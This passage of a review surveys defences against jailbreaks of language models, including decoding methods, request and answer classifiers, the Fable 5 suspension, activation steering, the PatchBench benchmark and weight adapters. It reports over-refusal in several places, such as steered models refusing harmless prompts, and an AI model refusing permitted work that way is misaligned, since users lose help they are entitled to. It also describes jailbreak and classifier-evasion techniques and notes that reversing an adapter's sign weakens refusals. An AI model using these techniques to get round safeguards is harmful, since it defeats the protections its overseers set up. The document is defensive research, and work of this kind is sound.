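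Wang and colleagues compared the small expert with fine-tuning the large model on the same kind of data. With 40 harmful tokens at the start, attacks on Llama2-7B succeeded 34.6% of the time without a defence, 9.7% with the expert and 10.0% after fine-tuning. For Vicuna-7B, the figures were 65.8%, 14.6% and 25.5%. Fine-tuning also had worse side effects. Vicuna-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 24.6 to 22.4 with the expert and to 11.0 after fine-tuning. On XSTest, a test of over-refusal, Llama2-7B wrongly refused 20.0% of harmless prompts without a defence, 20.8% with the expert and 29.6% after fine-tuning.

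The comparison covers one fine-tuning recipe on two models from 2023, so it doesn't establish that changing the decoding works better than retraining in general. The small expert also reduced performance more in the largest model. Llama2-13B's maths score fell from 32.3 to 26.5, probably because TinyLlama is poor at maths and its probabilities are mixed with the larger model's.

### A single neuron as a switch

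One way to limit this damage is to mix the probabilities only when the two models keep disagreeing. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, do this with a "neuron" that is not part of the language model. It is a running total that the decoding software keeps and updates at each token:

I = ½ · Σ |p(x) − pₑ(x)|

v ← (1 − 1/τ) · v + I

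The variable I measures how much the two models disagree about the next token, from 0 when they give identical probabilities to 1 when they have no token in common. The variable v is the running total of this disagreement, and τ sets how slowly earlier disagreement fades from it. When v reaches a threshold, the software mixes the two models' probabilities for the next token and resets v.

In the example above, I = ½ × (0.60 + 0.40 + 0.20) = 0.60. Suppose τ is 2, the threshold is 1, and the disagreement stays at 0.60. The total is 0.60 after the first token, 0.90 after the second and 1.05 after the third, which is above the threshold, so the expert begins to influence the output. If the models had agreed from the second token on, the total would have fallen to 0.30 and then 0.15, and the expert would have had no influence.

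The software chooses α once, before the answer begins. It asks the deployed model to rate the request from 0 to 10 for severity (S), for how directly someone could act on the answer, for signs of evasion, and for whether the request targets someone. With P₁ and P₂ as the two highest of the last three ratings, the overall risk is

r = max( S, ½S + ¼(P₁ + P₂) )

A request with S = 4 and other ratings of 9, 8 and 1 gets a score of 6.25. α is 0.9 for scores above 5 and 0.1 otherwise, so a disguised request can still get strong protection if the model detects the disguise. But the ratings come from the model under attack, so a jailbreak that makes it rate a request as harmless could also lower α.

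Shen and colleagues tested the three decoding methods on Vicuna-7B. All figures in the table are percentages. The first five rows give attack success rates, where lower is better. AutoDAN, like PAIR, writes jailbreaks automatically. In the last two rows, higher is better. FalseReject is a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, and a model's score falls when it refuses them.

| Test on Vicuna-7B | No defence | SafeDecoding | Small expert (Wang and colleagues) | Single neuron |
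|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96.0 | 0 | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| PAIR | 76.0 | 4.0 | 28.0 | 6.0 |
| AutoDAN | 86.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Answer begun with 10 harmful tokens | 66.7 | 65.8 | 26.4 | 4.8 |
| Answer begun with 40 harmful tokens | 67.0 | 65.8 | 30.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 21.5 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 17.8 |
| FalseReject | 79.2 | 49.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |

SafeDecoding remains slightly better at stopping attacks that let the model begin its own answer, while the single neuron is far better once the answer has already become harmful. The single neuron's lead over the small expert is less certain, because Wang and colleagues, who developed the small expert, reported an attack success rate of 14.6% with 40 harmful tokens, about half what Shen and colleagues measured for it.

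The FalseReject scores, where lower is worse, contradict the paper's claim that its method makes models safer "without increasing false rejection". The score fell by 14 points for Vicuna-7B, from 22.0% to 16.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 60.0% to 45.1% for Qwen3-8B, a newer model that was already hard to attack.

The evidence for the neuron itself is also weaker than it looks. Shen and colleagues compared it with a moving average of the disagreement. At a threshold of 1, GCG succeeded 96% of the time with the moving average and 4% with the neuron. But an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so the moving average would almost never trigger the switch. The neuron adds disagreements up, so it can easily pass 1. At a threshold of 0.5, GCG never succeeded with either method, and the neuron's only clear advantage was against PAIR, which succeeded 2% of the time with the neuron and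 14% with the moving average.

### What decoding needs and what it misses

All these methods need the next-token probabilities of both models, so a customer who receives only text can't use them. The models must also share a vocabulary, because the formula adds probabilities for the same token. Shen and colleagues say that differences in tokenisation limit how well their method transfers between model families. The expert also has to run alongside the deployed model, even with the neuron, because the software needs both sets of probabilities to update the total, even when it doesn't change the answer.

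Keeping the expert active for the whole answer doesn't guarantee that it will detect harm. The formula amplifies differences between the two models' next-token predictions, so it changes nothing where those predictions match. A dangerous plan presented as a story or a technical analysis can consist of words that both models rate as likely in context. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven jailbreaks, several of which disguise the request this way or interfere with the model's reasoning. On Qwen3-32B, SafeDecoding reduced their average success rate from 65% to 32%, but one attack on the model's reasoning still worked 80% of the time, compared with 86% without a defence.

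SafeSpec therefore judges each line of the answer as a whole. A small model (Qwen3-1.7B in this test) drafts the next line, and the large model checks its quality. A tiny classifier attached to the large model reads the activations at the end of the line and gives a safety score. If the score is too low, the software deletes the line, inserts a reminder to check for harm, and has the small model write 20 alternatives. It continues with the one that scores safest. If each alternative has an independent chance p of being safe, the chance that at least one of K is safe is

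1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each alternative independently has a 10% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one of 20 is safe is 88%. The reminder raises the chance for each alternative. On Qwen3-32B, attacks succeeded 7% of the time on average with the full method, 27% with a single alternative and 44% without the reminder. Over-refusal rose from 1% to 10%. The system ran about twice as fast as Qwen3-32B alone because the small model does most of the writing.

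Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tried ending the answer with a refusal as soon as the classifier raised an alarm. The attack success rate dropped to 1%, but the system refused 73% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The classifier had been raising false alarms before this change too, but the retries had corrected most of them. Blocking answers outright requires a much more accurate classifier.

### Classifiers that block requests and answers

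Unlike the decoding methods, a filter that blocks requests or answers can work without the guarded model's probabilities. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to filter requests and another to filter answers. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules on which content to block and which to allow. The developers could therefore respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples. The answer classifier ran while the model was still writing, so it could stop an answer that turned harmful partway through.

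Classifiers that read requests and answers separately can miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Others scattered a harmful question across a long text, so the request looked harmless too. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers then found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The new rate is about half the old one, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

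The new classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the team added a lighter first check. In the final version, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's own activations screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a larger classifier. This system used one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. On real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system.

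In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to all the test questions about weapons. Official testers had also found none in an earlier two-stage version, but experts outside the test programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and used Claude models whose sizes Anthropic doesn't publish.

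### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers to block dangerous uses.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

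Researchers at Amazon nevertheless got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

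The severity of the bypass is disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing code.

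Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the reported behaviour. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 users see a notice and the system sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

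The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that such tasks are the daily work of defending software, and that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos 5. Blocked requests are sent to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model.

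### What the 99% figure covers

The figure shows that the classifier stops the technique it was built to stop, but it isn't evidence that the classifier would stop new ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on or how much they varied. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong, but the post gives no results from those tests. Anthropic also says that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model and that it expects people to find more of them in Fable 5. It opened a programme for reporting them at the same time.

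Anthropic controls every weight of Fable 5 and could have retrained the model. It doesn't explain why it chose a classifier, but one plausible reason is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model. Retraining would also have removed the behaviour for Mythos 5's users, who need it for their work, unless Anthropic maintained two separate models. A classifier also leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged, so Anthropic had less to retest while access was suspended.

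In a later post, Anthropic set out what the cyber classifiers should block. Fable 5 is supposed to refuse clearly harmful tasks, such as writing ransomware, and risky tasks that security professionals also perform, such as developing exploits. It should usually allow tasks that mostly help defenders, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find, although the safety margin still blocks a large fraction of these tasks.

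The post also proposes rating the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools automatically gets 0. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would be at or near the bottom of this scale.

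Anthropic later loosened its restrictions on biology questions. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all of them blocked because it lacked a classifier that could separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it doesn't publish the share that get through. The update covered only biology, and the post reports no similar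 reduction in false alarms for coding.

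## Can adjusting internal activations repair a failure without breaking nearby behaviour?

Steering changes a model's activations so that the model itself refuses a request. A classifier can block a request, but it doesn't make the model less likely to answer one that gets through. Steering also needs no second model, but whoever applies it must be able to read and alter activations while the model runs.

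### Finding the refusal direction

In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, which act as the coordinates of a point. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that each has a single direction in its activation space that controls refusal.

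They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the tokens that the chat format places between the user's text and the model's answer. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

r = (1/N) Σ h(harmful prompt) − (1/M) Σ h(harmless prompt)

Here h is the activation at one layer and one of those token positions, and N and M are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual prompts, such as their topics. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2). Then r would be (4, 0), and moving an activation along r would change only its first number. Arditi and colleagues computed r for every layer and position, then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the version that controlled refusal best and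 changed other behaviour least.

Steering adds the direction to the activation as the model runs:

h′ = h + λr

The number λ sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues added r once (λ = 1), at a single layer and at every token position, and the models began to refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could strain the body. A repair has to avoid such refusals, but they are good evidence that the direction causes refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

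The formula remains in common use. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) applies it to prompts in several languages, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies it to 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. But harmful and harmless prompts differ in content as well as in whether the model refuses them, so the difference between their average activations reflects both. One way to separate the two is to compare harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. Another is to keep the prompt fixed and change only the start of the answer, such as from "Sorry, I can't" to "Sure! Let me".

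### When to steer, and how hard

In its simplest form, activation steering (AST) adds the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AlphaSteer*. With a refusal vector always added, Llama-3.1-8B blocked every attempt at all seven kinds of jailbreak they tried, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 92% to 4%. Qwen2.5-7B also blocked every attack, but its GSM8K maths score fell from 96% to 1%. The other three methods are designed to keep the refusals without this damage.

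Conditional activation steering, or CAST, adds a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, write it as

h′ = h + f · α · v, where f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

The vector v is the refusal direction and α is its strength. The condition vector c captures how activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. The software takes the part of h that lies along c (proj_c h) and measures its cosine similarity with h, which is high when h points mostly along c. If the similarity is on the harmful side of the threshold θ, the software adds v for the rest of the answer. An automated search picks the layer, the threshold and whether harmful prompts fall above or below it. On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the software checks layer 7 and adds v when the similarity is below 0.048.

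With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of 450 harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of 500 harmless ones, up from 1.0%. But the harmless prompts were everyday instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones, so the two were easy to tell apart. When Sheng and colleagues built their own version of CAST for three models, all three scored zero on two sets of maths problems. They attribute this to CAST mistaking the problems for malicious prompts. Its steering is either on or off, so one such mistake is enough to lose the whole answer.

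AdaSteer, from Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, calculates a strength for each prompt. Its authors noticed that jailbreaks whose activations lie further from refusal need a harder push, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. They fitted the line

λᵣ = wᵣ · pᵣ + bᵣ

where pᵣ is the prompt's position along the refusal direction, and wᵣ and bᵣ are constants chosen for each model. If a prompt at −2 needed a strength of 0.3 and one at −6 needed 0.5, a prompt at −4 would get 0.4.

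Some harmless prompts also lie far from refusal, and the line would give them a hard push as well. AdaSteer therefore measures each prompt along a second direction, the difference between harmless and harmful prompts that the model answers. As the model answers both groups, this difference should mostly reflect harmfulness. The position along it sets a second strength, λ_c, and the full formula is

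h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ_cv_c

AdaSteer (Zhao et al.) projects v_c onto the refusal direction, so it takes two measurements of a prompt but pushes along only one line. The second push is meant to cancel the first on harmless prompts. Across seven attacks, AdaSteer raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B blocked from 41% to 92%, but the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming that the model answered fell from 95% to 91%. Gemma-2-9B went from blocking 30% of attacks to 86%, and it also answered more of the harmless prompts.

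AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix should return zero for harmless prompts and r for harmful ones:

ΔH_b = 0 and ΔH_m ≈ R

Each column of H_b is the activation for one harmless prompt, each column of H_m is the activation for one harmful prompt, and every column of R is a copy of r. The first condition requires the rows of Δ to lie in the null space of H_b, which contains the directions in which every harmless activation has zero component. Suppose each activation had three numbers, and the third was always 0 on harmless prompts but about 1 on harmful ones. A matrix that multiplied r by the third number and ignored the other two would meet both conditions.

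To find the matrix for a real model, Sheng and colleagues first compute a projection P that removes everything the harmless activations contain. They set Δ = DP and choose D to minimise

‖DPH_m − R‖² + α‖DP‖²

The first term measures how far the pushes on harmful prompts are from r. The second keeps the matrix small so it doesn't overfit the examples. The problem has an exact solution, so no gradual training is needed.

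In practice the guarantee is only approximate. Across thousands of harmless prompts, almost every direction gets some use, so Sheng and colleagues treat the least-used directions as unused. Harmless prompts therefore still get a small push, and one unlike any in the sample could get a large one. In their own tests, AlphaSteer raised the share of attacks that Qwen2.5-7B blocked from 21% to 97%, and the model lost only one or two points on XSTest and on maths. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which calculates a strength for each token, reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on all three models it compared, most clearly on Qwen2.5-7B.

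Results are hard to reconcile across papers, even between two that share several authors. Zhao and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B with CAST blocked 8% of attempts using AIM, a role-playing jailbreak, while Sheng and colleagues report 91%. Without steering, the model blocked 6% in one paper and none in the other. The gap between 8% and 91% probably comes from differences in how the papers set up CAST, so a fair comparison needs a shared test and shared tuning.

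### PatchBench: testing next to the failure

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) count a harmful prompt as a repair target only if the model doesn't already refuse it. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, removed duplicates and unsuitable items by hand, and sent the remaining 15,314 to eight open models: Qwen2.5 3B and 14B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral 7B and Ministral 3 14B. From the resulting 122,512 answers, they used WildGuard, an automated safety classifier, to select the 6,380 that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked.

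A language model then compared these answers in pairs, and the team used the results to rank the answers with the Elo system from chess. People read the top 200 for each model and kept the 50 clearest, which left 400 verified failures, each tied to the model that produced it. About 39% concern weapons, 36% cyberattacks and the rest crime, fraud and abuse.

For each failure, another model (Mistral Large) wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen are still harmful:

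- ten paraphrases
- two translations, into French and Spanish
- three changes of punctuation
- three versions with spelling or grammar mistakes
- one with upper and lower case swapped

The other ten are harmless. Five keep the structure of the original request but replace its purpose, and five reuse its dangerous words in an innocent question. If the failure were a request for five ways to silence a pistol with household materials, a structural neighbour might ask for five ways to soundproof a door with household materials. A neighbour with the same words might ask why some countries let hunters use silencers. (These examples are invented.)

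The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, counting the original and its 19 variants, that the model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbours that it does not refuse. Higher is better for both. Canesse and colleagues tested the four steering methods on one model from each of four developers and also ran MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

| Model | Method | Correction | Preservation | MMLU |
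|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 40.1 | 98.6 | 66.49 |
| | AlphaSteer | 92.5 | 94.2 | 61.61 |
| | AdaSteer | 87.9 | 84.4 | 63.99 |
| | AST | 95.6 | 66.8 | 45.68 |
| | CAST | 82.5 | 82.4 | 63.05 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 32.2 | 99.2 | 62.00 |
| | AlphaSteer | 73.2 | 95.8 | 51.71 |
| | AdaSteer | 77.2 | 96.0 | 50.15 |
| | AST | 89.9 | 63.2 | 40.38 |
| | CAST | 67.5 | 91.4 | 60.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.28 |
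| | AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.78 |
| | AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.47 |
| | AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.09 |
| | CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.21 |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.40 |
| | AlphaSteer | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.21 |
| | AdaSteer | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.40 |
| | AST | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.20 |
| | CAST | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.88 |

Even without a patch, the models refused 18% to 40% of these prompts, so a rewording or a typo was sometimes enough to bring back a refusal.

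The correction score alone is not enough to judge a repair. Unconditional steering on Gemma 4B raised correction from 18.2 to 87.1 but lowered preservation from 98.8 to 28.4, so the patched model refused about seven in ten harmless neighbours. AdaSteer avoided most of this damage on the same model, keeping preservation at 86.7 with almost the same correction.

In that case, a 17-point drop in MMLU also signalled the problem. CAST on Llama 8B lowered MMLU by only 0.07 points, from 68.28 to 68.21, but it lowered preservation by 26.3 points, from 97.1 to 70.8. The model had begun to refuse about one in four harmless neighbours that it used to answer, and anyone who checked only MMLU would have missed this. On Gemma 4B, CAST lowered MMLU by 0.52 points and preservation by 22 points.

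A general test such as MMLU has too few questions resembling the failure for this loss to change the average score. CAST changes the model's activations only when its switch turns on, so the patched model usually computes exactly what it did before on a question about geography or contract law. The loss occurs on prompts close to the threshold, such as a novelist's question about poisons.

A patch needs to pass both the preservation and MMLU tests, because preservation can also stay high while MMLU falls. On Mistral 7B, AdaSteer kept preservation at 96.0 but lost almost 12 points on MMLU. AlphaSteer lost about 10 MMLU points on both Mistral 7B and Gemma 4B, with only a small loss of preservation. Preservation measures whether the model refuses, so an answer that steering has made worse still counts as preserved.

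### Which harmless prompts does a patch block?

Canesse and colleagues distinguish two kinds of local over-refusal. In lexical over-refusal, the patched model refuses a harmless prompt that shares dangerous words with the failure. In structural over-refusal, it refuses a harmless prompt that shares the failure's form, such as a question followed by multiple-choice options, but not its dangerous content.

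On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer caused little lexical loss but a lot of structural loss. Its patch had apparently learned to react to the shape of the requests. AdaSteer lost many prompts with dangerous words on the same model. CAST caused more structural than lexical loss on Llama 8B, but the reverse on Gemma 4B. AST did badly on both kinds of prompt in several models.

The distinction is useful to an engineer because the two problems call for different training examples. If a patch overreacts to certain words, the remedy is probably to add harmless prompts that contain them. If it overreacts to a prompt's format, it needs harmless prompts in the same format, which a developer might not think to collect. The paper doesn't test whether adding such prompts helps.

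### How far the PatchBench results go

The scores describe general patches, each built from many prompts. To build AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, Canesse and colleagues used about 300 harmful prompts that the model answered and 1,200 that it refused. CAST's condition vector came from 1,500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. AST used no failures; its direction came from 100 harmless prompts with refusing and compliant openings attached. Canesse and colleagues then tested each general patch on 50 failures per model. The results don't show how a patch built on a single failure would behave, or how 50 such patches would behave if a developer added them one after another. The paper names interference between repairs as a question for future work.

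The team tuned the methods' settings on held-out prompts from the same families as the test prompts, including harmless neighbouring prompts, so the patches were more likely to preserve behaviour on harmless prompts in the test than in ordinary use.

Results depend heavily on the settings. The strength chosen for AST was 0.25 on Mistral 7B and 550 on Gemma 4B, so a value that works on one model is no guide to the right value for another. This sensitivity is clearest in a further test on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Without steering, the model scored 18.0 on correction and 98.6 on preservation. With steering, the correction and preservation scores were 79.7 and 74.8 for AlphaSteer, 73.6 and 84.2 for AdaSteer, 62.5 and 94.5 for AST, and 44.6 and 94.6 for CAST.

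Canesse and colleagues read this as the same trade-off at a larger scale, and the method that corrected most did again preserve least. But AST, by far the most damaging method on the small models, was now among the least damaging, and AlphaSteer was the most damaging. A weaker setting for AST might explain the reversal. Either way, a developer can't rely on results from the small models to choose a method for a large one.

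PatchBench scores only refusals, so a harmful variant counts as uncorrected even if the model gives a safe but useful answer. WildGuard, which does the scoring, agreed with the majority of three human readers on 92.6% of 202 answers. It missed refusals somewhat more often than it labelled other answers as refusals. The exact figures also depend on which model writes the neighbouring prompts. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, the average ranking of the methods stayed the same, but CAST's preservation fell by another ten points on both Llama 8B and Gemma 4B.

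### HyperSafe: a network made for each customised model

Customising a model can accidentally weaken its refusals, and each customised version, or checkpoint, can fail differently. Training a separate repair for every checkpoint takes a lot of resources. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one network that outputs a repair for each one.

The method first runs 50 ordinary prompts from the checkpoint's own task, such as maths problems, and averages the activations at each layer. These averages are a fingerprint of how customisation changed the model. A hypernetwork, which is a second network with about 230 million parameters, uses the fingerprint to generate the weights of a small "side network" in a single pass. This takes less than a minute on one graphics processor and needs no harmful examples.

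The side network has 12 layers and is 3% to 4% of the size of the model. It reads the model's activations for each prompt and gives a score from 0 to 1. The system returns a refusal if the score is above 0.5. If the score is lower, the customised model answers as it would without the side network. HyperSafe is therefore a classifier that reads activations, not a method that steers them, and it can raise false alarms like any other classifier.

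Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 22 datasets. In each of three rounds, they trained the hypernetwork on 18 of the resulting checkpoints and tested it on the other four. The figures are percentages averaged over the 12 test checkpoints. The first three rows give the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, customised | With HyperSafe | Qwen2-7B, customised | With HyperSafe |
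|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 22.4 | 0.1 | 19.2 | 0.1 |
| AdvBench | 23.3 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| HEx-PHI | 22.2 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy on the customised task | 69.3 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 72.8 |

This is safer than the models were before customisation, when Llama-3-8B answered 4% of the BeaverTails prompts harmfully. The side networks that the hypernetwork made for LoRA models also worked on four Llama-3-8B checkpoints in which fine-tuning on the same tasks had changed all the weights. Accuracy falls only slightly on average, but the loss varies by task. Llama-3-8B lost about 3.5 points on classifying news stories and on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and less than half a point everywhere else.

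Each new checkpoint takes little work because Aliev and colleagues did most of it in advance. They fine-tuned the 18 training models, trained a side network for each on about 7,000 harmful prompts plus harmless ones from that model's task, and then trained the hypernetwork. Each base model needs its own hypernetwork. The range of training tasks also matters. When they left out the checkpoints trained to follow general instructions, harmful answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.05% to 4.88%.

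The largest gap in the evidence concerns over-refusal. The harmless prompts in these tests are quiz questions, maths and everyday instructions, and none was chosen because it sounds dangerous. PatchBench's neighbours would be a much harder test. With only 10 calibration prompts, the side network blocked more safe prompts and accuracy fell, which hints that the risk is real. Aliev and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks.

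Aliev and colleagues' comparison of HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, is misleading. They report a harmful rate on BeaverTails of 53.6% for Llama Guard 4 and 0.1% for HyperSafe. But the customised Llama models with no defence gave harmful answers to only 22.4% of those prompts on average, and adding a filter can't raise that rate. The 53.6% must count prompts that Llama Guard 4 let through, many of which the model would have refused or answered safely. They also don't compare HyperSafe with a single side network shared by all checkpoints, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from making a new one for each checkpoint.

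### Safety Direction Adapter: writing the direction into the weights

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, return to the refusal direction but store it as a change to the weights. They find a direction v in the original safety-trained model, scale it to length 1, and compute for certain weight matrices W

ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW)

For an input x, vᵀWx measures how far the matrix's output points along v. The patch adds λ times that amount along v. If the original matrix's output has a component of 2 in the direction of refusal, a patch with λ = 0.2 adds 0.4. If the component is −1, the patch adds −0.2, which pushes slightly away from refusal. The patch therefore strengthens a signal that is already present, whereas steering with a fixed vector gives every prompt the same push.

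The update has rank 1, so it fits into an ordinary LoRA file that an operator can load or remove. This suits systems that accept adapters but don't allow changes to activations. In the main version, each layer has its own direction and the patch changes two matrices per layer. For models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, finding the directions takes one to two minutes on a single Nvidia V100, an older graphics processor, using about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. The method requires no training, and the same file works for every checkpoint customised from that base model.

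Han and Takahashi tested it on models that other people had customised and published. They used 15 benchmarks and converted every result to a score out of 100, where higher is better. Each cell shows the average before and after the patch.

| Base model (customised versions) | Safety | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
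| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

The gains are much smaller than HyperSafe's, and over-refusal got worse in all four families. The trade-off was worst for the largest model, whose average across the four scores fell slightly, from 50.8 to 50.5. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B versions also scored lower overall with the patch than without it, which the averages don't show.

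Han and Takahashi also ran SafetyLock, which steers activations with directions taken from the base model, on those eight versions. It raised safety by 5.8 points, less than the adapter's 8.5, and cut the score for answering harmless requests by 13.8. RESTA, which changes weights throughout the model, raised safety by 5.9 and slightly improved the score on harmless requests.

The choice of harmless prompts used to find v affected the results. The main version used questions from the over-refusal and general-ability benchmarks. Han and Takahashi replaced them with everyday instructions for two checkpoints on which the patch had done badly. On Vikhr-Instruct, a customised Llama-3.2-1B, the effect on harmless requests went from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 1.2. On a Qwen3-1.7B checkpoint trained on harmful data, it went from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 4.5, though the safety gain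 shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. Two checkpoints chosen for their bad results can't establish a rule, but they suggest that part of the loss on harmless requests comes from the choice of examples and not from steering itself.

The scoring behind all these figures is weak. Three language models judged each answer, and they agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of about 276,000 items. Using one judge instead of the majority could turn a safety gain into a loss. Some labels were wrong. For example, one answer labelled a refusal began by saying when Pikachu first appeared. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the sizes of the changes as a rough guide. They also took the test prompts from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find the direction, and did not test jailbreaks optimised against the patched models.

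Publishing the adapter is also risky, because anyone who reverses the sign of ΔW gets a patch that weakens refusals. Han and Takahashi recommend reviewing how people might misuse such files, then releasing them in stages.

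## Can a small adapter replace full safety training?

Han and Takahashi calculated their adapter from activations, but an engineer can also train one on examples of refusals. Full retraining can use the same examples and the same starting model, so researchers can compare the two methods directly. Full retraining usually blocks at least as many harmful requests, but it often does much more damage to the model's other abilities.

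### The safety tax

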